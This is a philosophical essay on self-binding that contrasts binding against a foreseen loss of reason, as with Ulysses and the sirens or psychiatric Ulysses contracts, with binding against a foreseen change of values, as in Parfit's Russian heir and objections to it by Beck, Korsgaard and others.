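# Binding Oneself Against Lost Reason and Against Changed Values

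## What self-binding is, and two reasons for doing it

Self-binding means acting now to remove, delay or make less attractive an option that one expects to want later. Much of the literature calls it precommitment. The usual example is Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the sirens and still sail on. Most cases are more ordinary, such as leaving money at home before walking past the shops, handing the car keys to a friend before a party, or choosing a savings account that charges for early withdrawal. Organisations try to do something similar when they adopt rules that their own managers will find difficult to drop. People who bind themselves distrust a later decision, and they may do so for two quite different reasons. The person who makes that decision may reason badly, or may reason well but from values that the present person rejects.

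In *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1982) described a traveller who asks for a hotel room without a television because he expects to want to watch the late film. He would even pay extra to have the set disconnected. A traveller with that expectation would normally make sure the room had a television. Present and future wants often compete in ordinary planning too, since a week at the seaside now may use up the money for skiing next winter. But people who book a ski trip in summer want their winter preferences to settle what they do in winter, whereas Schelling's traveller acts in the morning, while he still can, to frustrate the preferences he expects to have that evening.

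For convenience, we can speak of an earlier self who makes the arrangement and a later self who faces it, though both are the same person at different times. Schelling claimed only that people act as if two selves took turns in command, but he also wondered whether this might be literally true.

### Elster's conditions

The standard analysis of self-binding comes from the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster, who proposed five conditions for it in his 1979 book *Ulysses and the Sirens*. Christina Rothwell (2025) quotes and examines them in *Ulysses Rebound*, a dissertation on whether constitutions can bind. In what follows, time 1 is the moment of binding and time 2 is the moment of temptation.

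The most important condition is that if the act at time 1 changes what the person can do at time 2, the new set of options must not include every old one. This excludes ordinary saving, where someone gives up a pleasure today in order to have more to choose from next year. *Rational Self-Commitment*, by the philosopher Bruno Verbeek (2007), states the condition more strictly, requiring the options left after binding to be a proper subset of those that would otherwise have been open. The looser wording has the advantage of covering penalties. A smoker who tells all his friends that he has quit can still smoke, but he has lost the option Elster describes as "Continue to smoke without any sarcastic comments" and gained the worse option of smoking with them.

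Binding oneself at time 1 must also mean overcoming less reluctance than one would have faced at time 2 had one done nothing. Asking the desk clerk at noon for a room without a television takes little willpower, but leaving the film off at eleven at night may take more than the traveller has. Otherwise binding would be useless, since anyone strong enough to bind himself would be strong enough to resist without it.

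Elster's remaining conditions mostly exclude similar cases that are not self-binding. The person must intend to make the later decision more likely, so a smoker who forgets his cigarettes has not bound himself. Binding must be an act, not an omission. It must also set off a causal process in the outside world, which rules out mere resolutions, since someone who has broken ten of them has little reason to rely on the eleventh.

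The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron objected to that causal condition. He argued that a drinker who gives his keys to a friend has started no mechanism, because the outcome depends on what the friend decides at midnight. Rothwell replies that giving up control at midnight was the drinker's aim. She seems right, but Waldron's observation still matters, because many of the most serious arrangements depend on other people, who can decline to carry them out. Elster (2007), in *Explaining Social Behavior*, mentions a Norwegian law under which people may commit themselves irrevocably to three weeks of psychiatric treatment. Elster thinks the scheme does not work because doctors have the right to keep such a patient but no duty to do so.

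A cocaine clinic in Denver, another of Elster's examples, used a tighter arrangement that combined a penalty with a delay. Doctors in treatment there could write a letter to the state medical board confessing their drug use and asking it to revoke their licences. The clinic kept the letter and posted it if the doctor tested positive. A patient could get the letter back by submitting a notarised declaration and waiting two weeks, but if he changed his mind during the wait, he had to wait another two weeks on any new attempt. Many patients started this procedure, but none completed it.

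### What people bind themselves against

In *Ulysses Revisited* (2000), the opening chapter of his later book *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster says people want protection from passion, preference change, and two kinds of time-inconsistency.

The classical reason for binding oneself is passion, a word Elster uses broadly to include drunkenness and psychosis. A man who knows he misbehaves when drunk may stay away from the office party, or bring his wife so that misbehaving would have worse consequences. The second reason is preference change, in which a person will simply want something else later, perhaps permanently.

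Time-inconsistency is a reversal of preference that needs no outside cause. One kind comes from how people discount the future. In an example of Elster's, a reward due in *t* periods is worth its size divided by (1 + *t*), and someone must choose between 3 units at time 6 and 10 units at time 9. At time 0, the small reward is worth 3/7, or about 0.43, and the large one 10/10, or 1, so the person plans to wait for the large one. At time 6, the small reward is worth 3 and the large one only 10/4, or 2.5, so the person takes the small one, although nothing has changed except the time.

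The other variety arises in dealings with other people. A threat or a promise can be worth making today but not worth carrying out later. Someone who foresees this, and knows that the other side does too, may want to bind himself so that the other side believes him.

This last motive belongs to a separate subject, which *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it* (Elster, 2003) calls strategic precommitment. A commander may burn the bridge behind his army to show the enemy that the army cannot retreat, or because he is afraid that he will run. If he does it to influence the enemy, he need not distrust his later judgement. Retreat might well be the sensible choice once the fighting starts, and he burns the bridge because the enemy can work that out. He is binding himself in the sense used here only if he does it because he fears he will run.

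Self-binding also differs from binding other people. In 1979 Elster suggested that periodic elections might be a way for voters to protect themselves against their own impulsiveness. By 2000 he had withdrawn the idea as a mistake, partly because constitutions may bind people other than those who wrote them, as when a majority binds a minority or one generation binds the next.

### Loss of reason and change of values

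Suppose a man of forty decides to give a large sum to an animal-rights campaign. The terms of a trust prevent him from signing the deed before the evening of his fiftieth birthday, and the offer lapses at midnight that night. He expects that he will refuse when the time comes, so he authorises his sister to sign for him and tells her to ignore any objections he makes.

Suppose he expects to refuse because he will be drunk. He drinks at every birthday, and drink makes him suspicious and mean with money. Suppose instead that he expects to be sober, calm and well informed, and to refuse because he will no longer believe in the cause. The sum, the deed, the date, the instructions to his sister and the refusal she will hear are the same in both cases.

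The drunk man suffers a loss of reason. He judges badly by his own standards, and at breakfast he will see it. Illness, terror or time pressure can have the same effect. The error can go in any direction, and Schelling remarks that friends should also stop a drunk man from giving all his money away. The man who has stopped believing in the cause has had a change of values. He judges competently and sincerely, but his ultimate concerns are different. At breakfast he will still think what he thought the night before, and he will be furious with his sister. The best-known example in philosophy is Derek Parfit's young Russian heir, who expects to lose his ideals in middle age.

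Elster's list does not follow this line exactly. Passion falls under loss of reason. Discounting more or less does too, because the person who grabs the small reward deplored doing so beforehand. Preference change is harder to place, as an example from Verbeek shows. He imagines a modern Ulysses walking home past a bar called the Sirens. In one version, Ulysses is weak-willed and goes in against his better judgement. In another, his reason stays intact but he comes to prefer the bar, so going in is rational on the orthodox theory of rational choice. Yet Verbeek argues that this second Ulysses may still hold to his earlier decision to go home because of the risk of last-minute mistakes, since he cannot be sure that his later preferences will correctly reflect the merits of beer and dinner. Verbeek is then treating the change of preference, at least in part, as a possible lapse of judgement.

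### Two things that look similar

A person may also reverse an earlier decision without a lapse in reason or a change in values, because he has new information or his circumstances have changed. New information concerns facts that already held at time 1 but that the earlier self did not know, while changed circumstances are facts that have come about since. Schelling imagines a smoker who has arranged to pay a forfeit if anyone catches him smoking. If research then shows that some people are immune to the harms of tobacco and that he is one of them, he has new information. If somebody invents harmless tobacco, his circumstances have changed. In both cases he wants what he always wanted, but he must still pay the forfeit if he is caught smoking. Schelling doubts that anyone could design a way out of a commitment meant to have none.

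Decision theorists draw a related distinction. Spohn, in *Why the Received Models of Considering Preference Change Must Fail*, calls a change of preference extrinsic when a change of belief brings it about, and intrinsic otherwise. Strohmaier and Messerli, in *Preference Change* (2023), distinguish fundamental changes in what people want from changes that happen because people learn something. They argue that fundamental preferences do sometimes change, but they also consider the sceptical view that only information ever does. On that view, a change of values would just be new information that nobody had identified.

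The birthday gift can illustrate all four possibilities.

| What differs at time 2 | Why the man refuses to sign | Would he stand by the refusal next morning? | Would he have accepted it at forty, had he known the reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of reason | He is drunk and suspects everyone of robbing him | No | No |
| Change of values | He no longer believes in animal rights | Yes | No |
| New information | He learns that the campaign's treasurer was already stealing from it ten years ago | Yes | Yes |
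| Changed circumstances | His business has since failed, and the gift would cost his family their home | Yes | Yes |

In practice the rows are harder to tell apart, partly because a person who wants to be free of a bond has a reason to misdescribe his case. Samuel Taylor Coleridge, trying to give up opium, hired a man to keep him out of druggists' shops by force. When the man did so, Coleridge told him, in the story Elster repeats, that "a shocking emergency has arisen" and that earlier instructions no longer counted. Coleridge was claiming that his circumstances had changed, but more likely he just wanted opium.

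### Whose will should prevail

A Ulysses contract puts someone in the position of Coleridge's hired man. One person asks another to hold them to an earlier decision and to ignore a later attempt to cancel it. In the psychiatric version, which Schelling discusses, a patient authorises a psychiatrist to have them committed during a future episode, even if they refuse treatment at the time.

An advance directive is a set of instructions about medical care that a person writes while competent, to guide doctors and relatives when that person can no longer make decisions. For example, a person may use one to refuse resuscitation or tube feeding.

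Each of these arrangements needs a reason why the earlier wishes should prevail over the later ones. Coming first is hardly reason enough, since with an ordinary will the latest valid version counts. Schelling also warned that the wrong self might act first and use its turn to secure its power over the other. The economist Asen Ivanov (2023), in *Dynamic Inconsistency, Commitment, and Welfare in Strategic Settings*, finds it "normatively ambiguous" whether a single inconsistent person chooses better ahead of time or in the moment. Krzysztof Pelc (2026), a scholar of international relations, writes in *Ulysses Unbound* that he asks his graduate students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust.

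Elster relates that Mao Zedong had standing orders for his staff to ignore anything he commanded after taking his sleeping pills. One night, after taking the pills, Mao told an aide to invite the American table tennis team to China. The aide had to decide quickly which order to follow, so he asked Mao whether his words counted. Mao said yes and told him to hurry. The invitation went out, and it began relations between China and the United States.

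## Ulysses and the sirens: binding against a foreseen loss of reason

The story of Ulysses, or Odysseus in Greek, comes from book 12 of Homer's *Odyssey* (in A. T. Murray's 1919 translation). The night before he sails from her island, the goddess Circe warns him about the sirens, who sit in a meadow beside a heap of human bones. Their singing draws in every sailor who comes near, and none of those sailors gets home. Circe tells Ulysses to row past and to stop his men's ears with wax. If he wants to listen, the men can tie him hand and foot to the mast, and if he begs them to let him go, they must tie him tighter.

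Once they are at sea, Ulysses tells the crew Circe's advice, because he thinks it wrong that only one or two of them should know it. Circe had left it to him whether to listen to the sirens, but he tells the men that she ordered him to. The wind drops near the island, so the crew take in the sail and row. Ulysses softens some wax and fills their ears with it, and they tie him up. The sirens sing that they know everything the Greeks and Trojans suffered at Troy and everything that happens on earth, and that a man who listens leaves wiser. Ulysses longs to hear more and signals with his eyebrows for the men to untie him. They keep rowing, while two of them, Perimedes and Eurylochus, tie him with more rope. Once the song is out of earshot, the crew take out the wax and set him free.

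### Why the crew may ignore the second order

Ulysses is captain both when he orders the crew to tie him up and when he signals with his eyebrows for them to untie him. A captain's new order normally replaces his old one, and most people also accept a waiver rule, by which anyone of sound mind can release others from a promise they made to him. So the crew need some reason to disregard the signal. Pelc raises this problem by asking his students which Ulysses to trust.

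The crew have one good reason to keep Ulysses tied up that has nothing to do with what he wants, since they would die too if the ship turned towards the island. Harriet Standing and Rob Lawlor (2019), in *Ulysses Contracts in Psychiatric Care*, remove this complication by imagining that the ship is on autopilot, nobody else is in danger, and only a controller on shore can release Ulysses from the mast. The controller has agreed to keep him there until he is safely past the song, but Ulysses now asks over the radio to be let go.

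The controller could answer that Ulysses himself said the second request would not count. He did, but people can say that about anything, and we still need to know why his saying it should settle the matter. A better answer looks at what Ulysses wants while he is begging:

1. Before the song, Ulysses wants to live and to get home to Ithaca.
2. He still has these aims while he listens.
3. The song leaves him unable to act on them. If he were free, he would make for the meadow and die there.
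4. Keeping him tied therefore serves aims that he has at that moment.
5. People should normally obey his orders about himself because giving them is his way of pursuing his aims. Obeying this one would defeat them.
6. So the crew, or the controller, may keep to the first order.

On this argument, the crew are helping Ulysses by the standards he holds even while tied to the mast. They need not think that his earlier self has more authority than his present self, and they are not imposing their own opinion of what would be good for him.

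The argument depends mostly on step 2, and Homer gives it some support. The stronger evidence is Circe's warning that the sirens beguile everyone who comes to them. Those sailors presumably cared about different things, so a sound that brings them all to the same meadow seems more likely to disable judgement than to persuade. Ulysses' behaviour once he is free is weaker evidence. He does not complain or ask to go back, and when the men drop their oars in terror at the surf ahead, he goes round the ship cheering them up and gives the steersman his course. But he might have done the same if the song had replaced his aims for a quarter of an hour and they had then returned.

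### If the song gives him new aims

Suppose instead that Ulysses hears the song, understands that he will die among the bones, and sincerely decides that learning what the sirens know matters more to him than Ithaca. Step 2 is then false, and step 3 fails too, because he is reasoning well from his current aims and only the ropes stop him from acting on them. Keeping him tied serves aims he used to have. The crew may still have reasons to row on, such as wanting to save his life or believing that he will soon think differently, but they can no longer say they are helping him by his own standards.

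The sirens' song in Homer fits more than one reading. The Dickinson College Commentaries point out that the sirens promise Odysseus the kind of knowledge that bards deliver elsewhere in the poem. He was already curious before he heard them, since he chose the ropes when he could have had wax in his ears like everyone else. The sirens also tell him that their listeners sail on, which Circe has told him is false. If he signals to the crew because he now believes the sirens, he has been deceived but still wants to get home, so the argument survives. It fails only if he would go to the meadow knowing that the bones there are those of earlier listeners.

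Standing and Lawlor imagine how such a man might talk. He knows that everyone who has tried to reach the sirens has died, but he says this proves only that the attempt is very risky. He might be the first to succeed, and at worst he would die happy while trying something extraordinary. This Ulysses might well pass an ordinary test of competence, which checks whether a person can understand and retain information, reason about it and communicate a decision. Standing and Lawlor conclude that anyone who would still release him holds an extreme position. Most readers will probably agree, but they have been told that he is under a spell. A man who had really changed his mind about what makes a good life or a good death could make the same speech.

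### Ulysses outside the bar

Verbeek's story of a bar called the Sirens distinguishes these possibilities more clearly. Penelope has dinner waiting in the suburb of Ithaca, and Ulysses knows that his friends in the bar will call him over. At time 1, he decides to go home. Verbeek asks what that decision contributes at time 2, and the answer differs between three scenarios.

In the first case, Ulysses prefers to be at home throughout, so he doesn't need the decision and can simply walk past. In the second, he is weak-willed, and the decision is not enough, because a temptation strong enough to overcome his judgement can overcome his decision as well. In the third, he will keep his ability to reason but change his mind about how a few beers compare with dinner and a good night's sleep.

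Elster would give Ulysses the same advice in the second and third scenarios: make sure that he cannot enter the bar or will not want to. Ulysses could take another road home, leave a large sum with a friend who may keep it if Ulysses goes in, or use hypnosis or drugs to make himself unreceptive to the bar's attractions. Elster kept this approach in *Ulysses Revisited*, using the same set of devices against both passion and preference change, including keeping oneself from knowing that an option exists.

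According to Verbeek, Elster treats the two scenarios alike because he defines preferring one thing to another as choosing it when offered both. On that definition, nobody can choose against his own preference, so a Ulysses who will prefer the bar at time 2 will go in unless he has changed something beforehand. Elster's later work suggests another reason. He argues that an altruistic person would refuse a "selfishness pill" because he would judge its effects by the concerns he has before taking it. By the same reasoning, an evening at the bar looks just as bad from time 1 whether weakness or a new preference leads to it.

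Verbeek objects that Elster's account gives the decision itself no role. Taking another road may explain why Ulysses does not enter the bar, but Verbeek wants an explanation of why he should not enter it. He makes a similar objection to the legal philosopher Scott Shapiro, who argued that a genuine decision itself removes the other option. Verbeek replies that if this were true, weakness of will would be very easy to cure, and we could never blame Ulysses for deciding to go home and then spending the night drinking.

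Verbeek treats the decision as a plan, and holds that a plan should stand unless new information turns up. In the third scenario, Ulysses already knew at time 1 that his preference would change, so the change is not new information and gives him no reason to reconsider. But to explain why the plan should have outweighed the foreseen preference, Verbeek relies on the earlier self being the better judge. That explanation does not apply to someone whose later judgement is good but whose ultimate concerns have changed.

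The philosopher Chrisoula Andreou also thinks devices may have a narrower use than Elster supposed. Her *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* examines arguments that a rational person can be resolute, meaning willing to stick to a plan against her current preferences. If so, paying to remove an option may be needlessly roundabout, and people might need such devices only to make up for being irrationally irresolute. Elster's advice would then suit the second scenario but not the third.

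Elster does seem right that the same devices work in both scenarios. If Ulysses takes another road, he stays out of the bar whatever would have drawn him in, and because he needs nobody's help, nobody has to decide whether he is entitled to bind himself. But if he relies on another person, such as a friend he asks to stand at the door and hold him back by force, that person has to care which scenario Ulysses is in.

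### Whose values count at time 2

In *Binding the Self*, the philosopher Andrew Franklin-Hall (2023) proposes a principle the friend could use to decide what to look for. He asks why a person's will at time 2 should lack the authority it had at time 1. He compares the earlier and later will by one standard, the values that "remain attributable" to the person at time 2. Under his principle, people have authority to make a Ulysses contract only insofar as their earlier will expresses those values better than their later will does.

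If Ulysses still wants to live and get home, his earlier order to tie him tighter expresses his values better than his eyebrow signals to be released, and the crew are acting on his authority. If the song has given him new values, and he would now give up returning to Ithaca to learn what the sirens know, the signals express his values better. The earlier order then has no authority over him, and the crew would need another justification for keeping him tied. Likewise, the sister in the birthday example could sign for her brother when he is drunk, but not when he is sober and has stopped believing in the cause.

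The principle also works if Ulysses, at the mast, cares about both Ithaca and the song. Tied up, he hears the song and still gets home, whereas if the crew let him go he loses Ithaca. His first order, to keep him tied, therefore expresses the two values together better than his second, to release him.

The principle depends heavily on the word "attributable". A man under anaesthetic still loves his children, so a value can belong to someone who is not feeling it or acting on it. But if values stayed attributable to people however sincerely and thoughtfully they gave them up, nobody could ever escape an old commitment, and the principle would lose its point. Some cases fall awkwardly in between. If the song replaced Ulysses' aims completely, but only for a quarter of an hour, it is not obvious whether Ithaca was still one of his values during that time. In *Remaining True to Ourselves* (2024),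 Franklin-Hall has since taken up the related problem of whether people who make choices for someone with dementia should still consider values that the person has lost their grip on.

### Psychiatric contracts

Elster quotes Seneca on people who know that they become unreasonable when ill and who order others not to obey them at such times. The modern psychiatric contract usually concerns an illness that comes and goes, such as bipolar disorder or schizophrenia. Standing and Lawlor repeat the bioethicist Ryan Spellecy's story of Lucy, a professor of microbiology with paranoid schizophrenia. Medication controls her illness well and has few side effects. Every so often, she decides that she has gone so long without a relapse that she can stop taking it. She becomes distrustful, then paranoid, and starts to hear voices. Eventually she disappears and lives on the streets until the police arrest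 her and take her to an emergency room. Doctors stabilise her with medication, she goes back to work, and the cycle begins again.

Standing and Lawlor call the period between being well and relapsing "spiralling". Prompt treatment at this stage might still prevent the relapse, but many patients remain legally competent, so doctors have to accept their refusal of treatment. This is the hard case for a Ulysses contract, and John Davis (2008) addresses it in *How to Justify Enforcing a Ulysses Contract When Ulysses is Competent to Refuse*. A contract that takes effect only after the patient has become incompetent is much less controversial.

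A spiralling patient is only partly like Ulysses. Lucy stops her medication because she is mistaken about the facts, and she presumably still wants her health and her career, so step 2 of the argument looks fairly safe. Step 3 is weaker, because she may still be able to understand and weigh up what her doctors tell her. For other patients, step 2 is also doubtful, because the warning signs that Standing and Lawlor list include changes of personality and an altered sense of priorities as well as faulty reasoning.

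They answer the doubt about step 3 by arguing that competence comes in degrees. They borrow an argument from Lawlor's earlier work: he can become more competent at the guitar by practising, whereas nobody can become more two-legged. The law does treat competence as a threshold, but a threshold has to be a point on some scale, and Lawlor argues that the scale can only be competence itself. A patient may therefore be above the threshold both when she signs the contract and when she refuses treatment, yet be less competent the second time. Doctors could compare the two levels directly, or keep a threshold but set it higher for patients who have made a contract.

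A higher threshold seems the better choice. Everyone's competence rises and falls, and few people would say that a decision someone makes when tired on Friday must give way to one she made when fresh on Monday. Directly comparing levels of competence would have that result unless something else limited it, whereas the higher threshold would apply only to people who had asked for protection. Neither version gives doctors a reason to override someone who has changed her values but is as competent as before. But Standing and Lawlor do not rely on degrees of competence alone. They also say that when two competent decisions conflict, a key question is which fits better with what the person finds meaningful in life.

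Theo van Willigenburg and Patrick Delaere (2005) had already defended psychiatric contracts on similar grounds. In *Protecting autonomy as authenticity using Ulysses contracts*, they argue that a contract protects authenticity, which means being guided by one's "deepest identity conferring concerns". They reject the claim, often made by supporters, that it strengthens a patient's control over her own life. A competent refusal also exercises that control, so an appeal to control supports both the contract and the refusal. An appeal to authenticity can favour one of them, because Lucy's refusal might be competent and still be out of keeping with the concerns that make her who she is.

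A doctor who dislikes a patient's new values could wrongly call them inauthentic. A man with bipolar disorder might decide, during a long spell of good health, that he would rather live with his highs and lows than with the dullness he feels on medication. His new values may still be authentic. Franklin-Hall's principle handles this case better, because it counts only the values he still holds at time 2, however deeply he once held others.

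### The charge of paternalism

Critics have long called psychiatric contracts paternalistic because a doctor who enforces one overrides what a legally competent patient is asking for now, supposedly for the patient's own good. Philosophers call interference with a competent and informed choice strong or hard paternalism. Weak or soft paternalism, which is much easier to defend, allows interference only when there is reason to doubt that the choice is competent or informed.

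In *Ulysses Contracts*, his 2002 dissertation, Spellecy traced the objection to a model of practical reasoning that considers only a person's desires and beliefs. He preferred the planning theory, which Verbeek also uses. On that theory, a patient who signs a contract has formed a plan, and Spellecy argued that if forming it was rational, enforcing the contract respects her wishes and is not paternalism. In *Reviving Ulysses contracts* (2003), he made the more modest claim that doctors may enforce some contracts as a form of weak paternalism. This claim is safer, since people can abandon plans as well as passing desires, and a patient who has rationally given up her plan no longer wants it enforced.

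Standing and Lawlor defend the contracts as soft paternalism by comparing a spiralling patient to a man about to cross a damaged bridge. A bystander who cannot warn him may grab him, in case he does not know about the damage. If he knew and still wants to cross, a soft paternalist lets him go. Doctors may likewise be unable to tell whether a patient is spiralling or has truly changed her mind, and treating her gives them time to find out. A crew of soft paternalists could tell Ulysses that he is free to return to the island once he can no longer hear the song. John Stuart Mill argued that the state should not enforce a contract by which someone sells himself into slavery. Standing and Lawlor reply that a slave loses his liberty for good, whereas their patients could change or cancel the contract when they are well.

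Another objection is that treating people against their will harms them, while leaving them untreated only allows harm to happen. Standing and Lawlor accept that doing harm is generally worse. But they argue that a doctor has a duty of care to a vulnerable patient who asked for help in advance, so ignoring the contract would be a kind of neglect comparable to doing harm. They admit that this only produces a stalemate, which they need their other arguments to break.

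The comparison with the bridge is imperfect because psychiatric treatment changes the state of mind in which the patient later judges the treatment. Holding a man by the arm does not change his opinion of bridges, and the song's effect on Ulysses wears off without anyone altering his mind. The patient's later gratitude is good evidence for the contract only if the treatment restored her judgement, which is part of what the two sides dispute. Her gratitude is stronger evidence if she felt the same way after earlier episodes and wrote the contract because of them.

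Soft paternalism also supports only temporary restraint. If the crew rowed Ulysses well out of earshot, untied him and gave him a week to recover, and he still calmly preferred the sirens' meadow to Ithaca, they would have to let him go.

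## The Russian heir: binding against a foreseen change of ideals

A young Russian in the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He then asks his wife to promise that she will refuse her consent if he ever changes his mind. "I regard my ideals as essential to me," he tells her. If he loses them, he wants her to think that he no longer exists, and to see her husband then as only a later self of the man she married. In middle age his ideals do fade. He asks her to revoke the document and says he releases her from the promise.

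Derek Parfit first described the case in *Later selves and moral principles* (1973) and retold it with a few additions in his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. In the second version, the young man calls his later self "corrupted".

Parfit thinks the wife could reasonably refuse. She may feel that she has obligations to two different people and that doing what her husband now asks would betray the young man she loved. She is in much the same position as the sister in the birthday example when her brother turns up sober, but Parfit gives the wife an argument for refusing.

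### The general's second order

The wife's difficulty is that she made the promise to her husband, so by the waiver rule he can release her from it, just as a woman who decides to walk to the station can release the neighbour who promised to drive her. In *Methods of Ethics*, the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick discusses promises whose circumstances have changed since they were made. He expects nearly everyone to agree that the person who received such a promise ought to release the person who made it, and he finds it hard to say what follows if the recipient refuses. His discussion assumes that the recipient has the power to grant that release.

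According to Parfit, most of us think the waiver rule applies whatever a promise contains, even if it is a promise to ignore a later release. He compares such a promise to a general's order to attack at dawn and disregard any later order to the contrary. If the general later tells his troops to forget the attack and retreat, they should retreat, because his order today cannot take away his authority to give a different one tomorrow.

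Some promises seem to be exceptions. A smoker asks a friend never to give him cigarettes, even if he begs, and the friend may rightly ignore the begging. Parfit's explanation is that addiction clouds judgement, as extreme pain or stress can, or the sirens' song. The wife could treat her husband's request in the same way if she thought his change of mind showed that he could no longer judge well. Parfit asks us to suppose that she thinks nothing of the kind. Her problem is then as follows:

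1. She promised her husband that she would not consent.
2. A person of sound mind can always release others from a promise made to him.
3. Her husband is of sound mind.
4. He has released her.
5. So if he is the one she promised, she is free to consent.
6. She must therefore go on refusing only if he is, in some sense, not the one she promised.

Involving his wife does not by itself let the young man avoid step 2. Philosophers have often doubted that people can owe duties to themselves, since they could release themselves whenever they liked. Making a promise to someone else usually solves that problem, because the other person decides whether to release the promisor. But here the wife makes the promise to him, so he still decides. Franklin-Hall's principle would release her too, since the values that remain attributable to the older man are mostly his new ones. Parfit accepts the waiver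 rule for the sake of the example and looks for a sense in which the young man no longer exists.

### How the young man could have gone

Parfit thinks that being the same person over time consists in continuity of body and mind, and not in anything further, such as a soul. The mental part is made up of direct links, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an intention, or keeping a belief, a desire or a character trait. Parfit calls these links connectedness. It comes in degrees, since most people have far more links to themselves last week than to themselves thirty years ago. Continuity is a chain of such links. A woman who remembers nothing of some day in her childhood is still connected to it through this chain if, on every day since then, she remembered the day before.

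Parfit compares a life to the history of a country. Historians speak of medieval England and post-imperial England because the links between them are weak, and nobody thinks there is a hidden fact about exactly when medieval England ended. When the links within a life grow weak, we may similarly speak of successive selves. He warns that when we speak this way, we have not discovered a new kind of thing. The Russian has one body and one name throughout, and calling him a later self implies only that his links with his youth are now weak.

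If every psychological link between the young Russian and his older self counted equally, losing his political ideals would hardly weaken the connection enough to make the older man someone else. The older man still remembers his wedding and probably still tells the same jokes. But David Velleman points out in *Persons in Prospect* that Parfit gives more weight to links that are distinctive of a person or that the person values in himself. The young man calls his ideals essential, so losing them counts for more.

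If the young Russian has gone, his wife's promise is like one made to someone who has died. If a woman promises a dying friend that she will help his children, nobody can release her after his death. People can avoid this by promising to help someone and all his later selves. The young Russian instead asks for a promise to his present self alone.

Parfit does not claim that the wife's conclusion follows strictly from his view of identity. He also assumes that when a morally important fact holds to a lesser degree, we can more plausibly say that it matters less. In a note to the 1973 paper, he separates two uses of the phrase "later self". It can mean that the links have weakened, or it can add that this weakening has moral significance. The wife has to mean it in the second sense, but the facts about her husband's mind establish only that the links have weakened.

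Parfit also considers the worry that people could use such language to escape their obligations, for instance by saying that only a past self robbed the bank this morning. He replies that people may say such things insincerely, but that the wife cannot choose what she believes, and she believes that the young man has gone. Her sincerity does not seem enough to settle the matter, since the land belongs to her husband, and he may believe just as sincerely that he is the man she married.

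### Beck's objections

In *Parfit and the Russians*, the philosopher Simon Beck (1989) accepts Parfit's view of promises for the sake of argument and tries to show that it does not support the wife. Parfit finds it plausible that people can bind only their present selves, even when they say "I, and all my later selves, shall help you." Beck first applies this to the land, which the older man will inherit. If the older man is a new self, the young man has signed away someone else's inheritance, but if they are the same self, the older man can release his wife from her promise.

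Parfit can answer half of this. The older man has promised nothing. His wife made the promise, and it was about her own consent, so the young man has not bound another self by a promise of his own. The document is harder to defend. By signing it, the young man disposes of the older man's property, and the law would allow this because it regards them as one person. In 1973 Parfit suggested that later selves might inherit commitments, as some people think children inherit those of their parents, but he added that most of us do not think this about children. An heir who takes over a dead man's debts normally also takes over the right to collect or forgive what others owed the dead man. If the older man inherits the commitment to give away the land, he might well also inherit the power to release his wife from her promise.

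Beck next points out that the wife may have changed too. He assumes that about twenty years pass before the request, and Parfit himself said that he remembered very little of his life twenty years earlier. If the husband has become a new self in that time, the wife probably has too, and then the woman he is asking never made the promise. Parfit can fairly reply that he introduced the example as a rare case in which one person changes much more than the other. But Beck adds that even a wife who has changed less is only weakly linked to the bride she was, so on Parfit's view her promise has lost some of its force. The young man's precaution works only if his wife changes much less than he does.

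Parfit seems least able to answer Beck's point about the links that survive. A man who stops being a socialist keeps most of his memories, projects and habits of character. Beck says the wife made her promise to her husband, and "not only to the socialist aspect of him". If she keeps some obligation because she is partly the woman who promised, he should keep some power to release her because he is partly the man who received the promise. Beck thinks we cannot tell whether these cancel out. Parfit could reply that the ideals count for more than everything else because the young man valued them most. But the older man may say that what he values most in himself is his devotion to his family, which he has had since boyhood, and we would need a reason to prefer the young man's ranking. The wife must still either sign or not sign, and it is unclear how her husband's partial power to release her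 should affect that choice.

Beck also extends the argument to the marriage. If promises are made to selves, the wedding vows lapsed when the young man ceased to exist, and the woman is now his widow. Revoking the document requires his wife's consent, so nobody can revoke it. Parfit can reply that marriage is a legal tie between persons and that he never meant successive selves to replace persons in law. This is a good answer to the puzzle about the widow, but he must still explain why a marriage should survive the change when the husband's power to release his wife from her promise does not.

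### Becoming very different

Other philosophers doubt that someone who changes as the Russian does should count as a new self. Christine Korsgaard, in *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* (1989), argues that people have practical reasons to regard themselves as one agent over time, even if Parfit is right that no deep fact unites them. A person has only one body to act with, and careers, friendships and family lives make sense only over long periods. Parfit compares a person to a nation, but Korsgaard prefers to compare a person to a state, which has a constitution and an agreed way of making decisions. By that comparison, the older Russian can cancel what the younger one arranged, much as a new government can repeal old laws.

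Korsgaard adds that someone can change drastically and remain the same person, provided that she brings the changes about herself or is responsible for the reactions that produce them. Changes made by a surgeon who altered her brain without asking would not meet this condition. If the Russian spent years managing farms, argued with his friends and slowly decided that socialism was a mistake, he would have brought the change about himself. It is less clear whether he would have done so if his ideals faded, because that can happen without his noticing. But Korsgaard also allows that people can make a belief that simply arose in them more their own by endorsing it on reflection. The older man could do that before he speaks to his wife.

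Her argument follows Kant in separating the standpoint of deciding what to do from that of explaining behaviour. Anomaly (2008), in *Personal identity and practical reason*, criticises Kantian replies of this sort, which try to keep Parfit's metaphysics from affecting practical decisions. Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?*, gives a similar reply that does not depend on Kant. He says that he treats his whole life as a project, which allows him to marry, apply for a thirty-year mortgage or start scholarly work that will take twenty years. Losing connectedness does not change how much he cares about his future, so long as the loss is within the normal human range. He grants that a radical enough loss might put a possible future outside the project.

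Growing conservative in middle age hardly seems a radical enough change. Adams's view helps the young man in one respect, since it explains why he may plan decades ahead without treating his older self as a stranger. But it helps the older man just as much, because the life is still his to shape.

### A young bigot

Suppose the heir to a neighbouring estate hates people of another religion, several hundred of whom farm there as tenants. He means to evict them when he inherits, but he fears that travel and age will make him tolerant. So he signs a document that will evict them automatically. He can revoke it only with his wife's consent, which she promises to refuse. He says that his convictions are essential to him and that a tolerant husband would be only his corrupted later self. Twenty years later he is tolerant, clear-headed and ashamed, and he begs her to help him stop the evictions.

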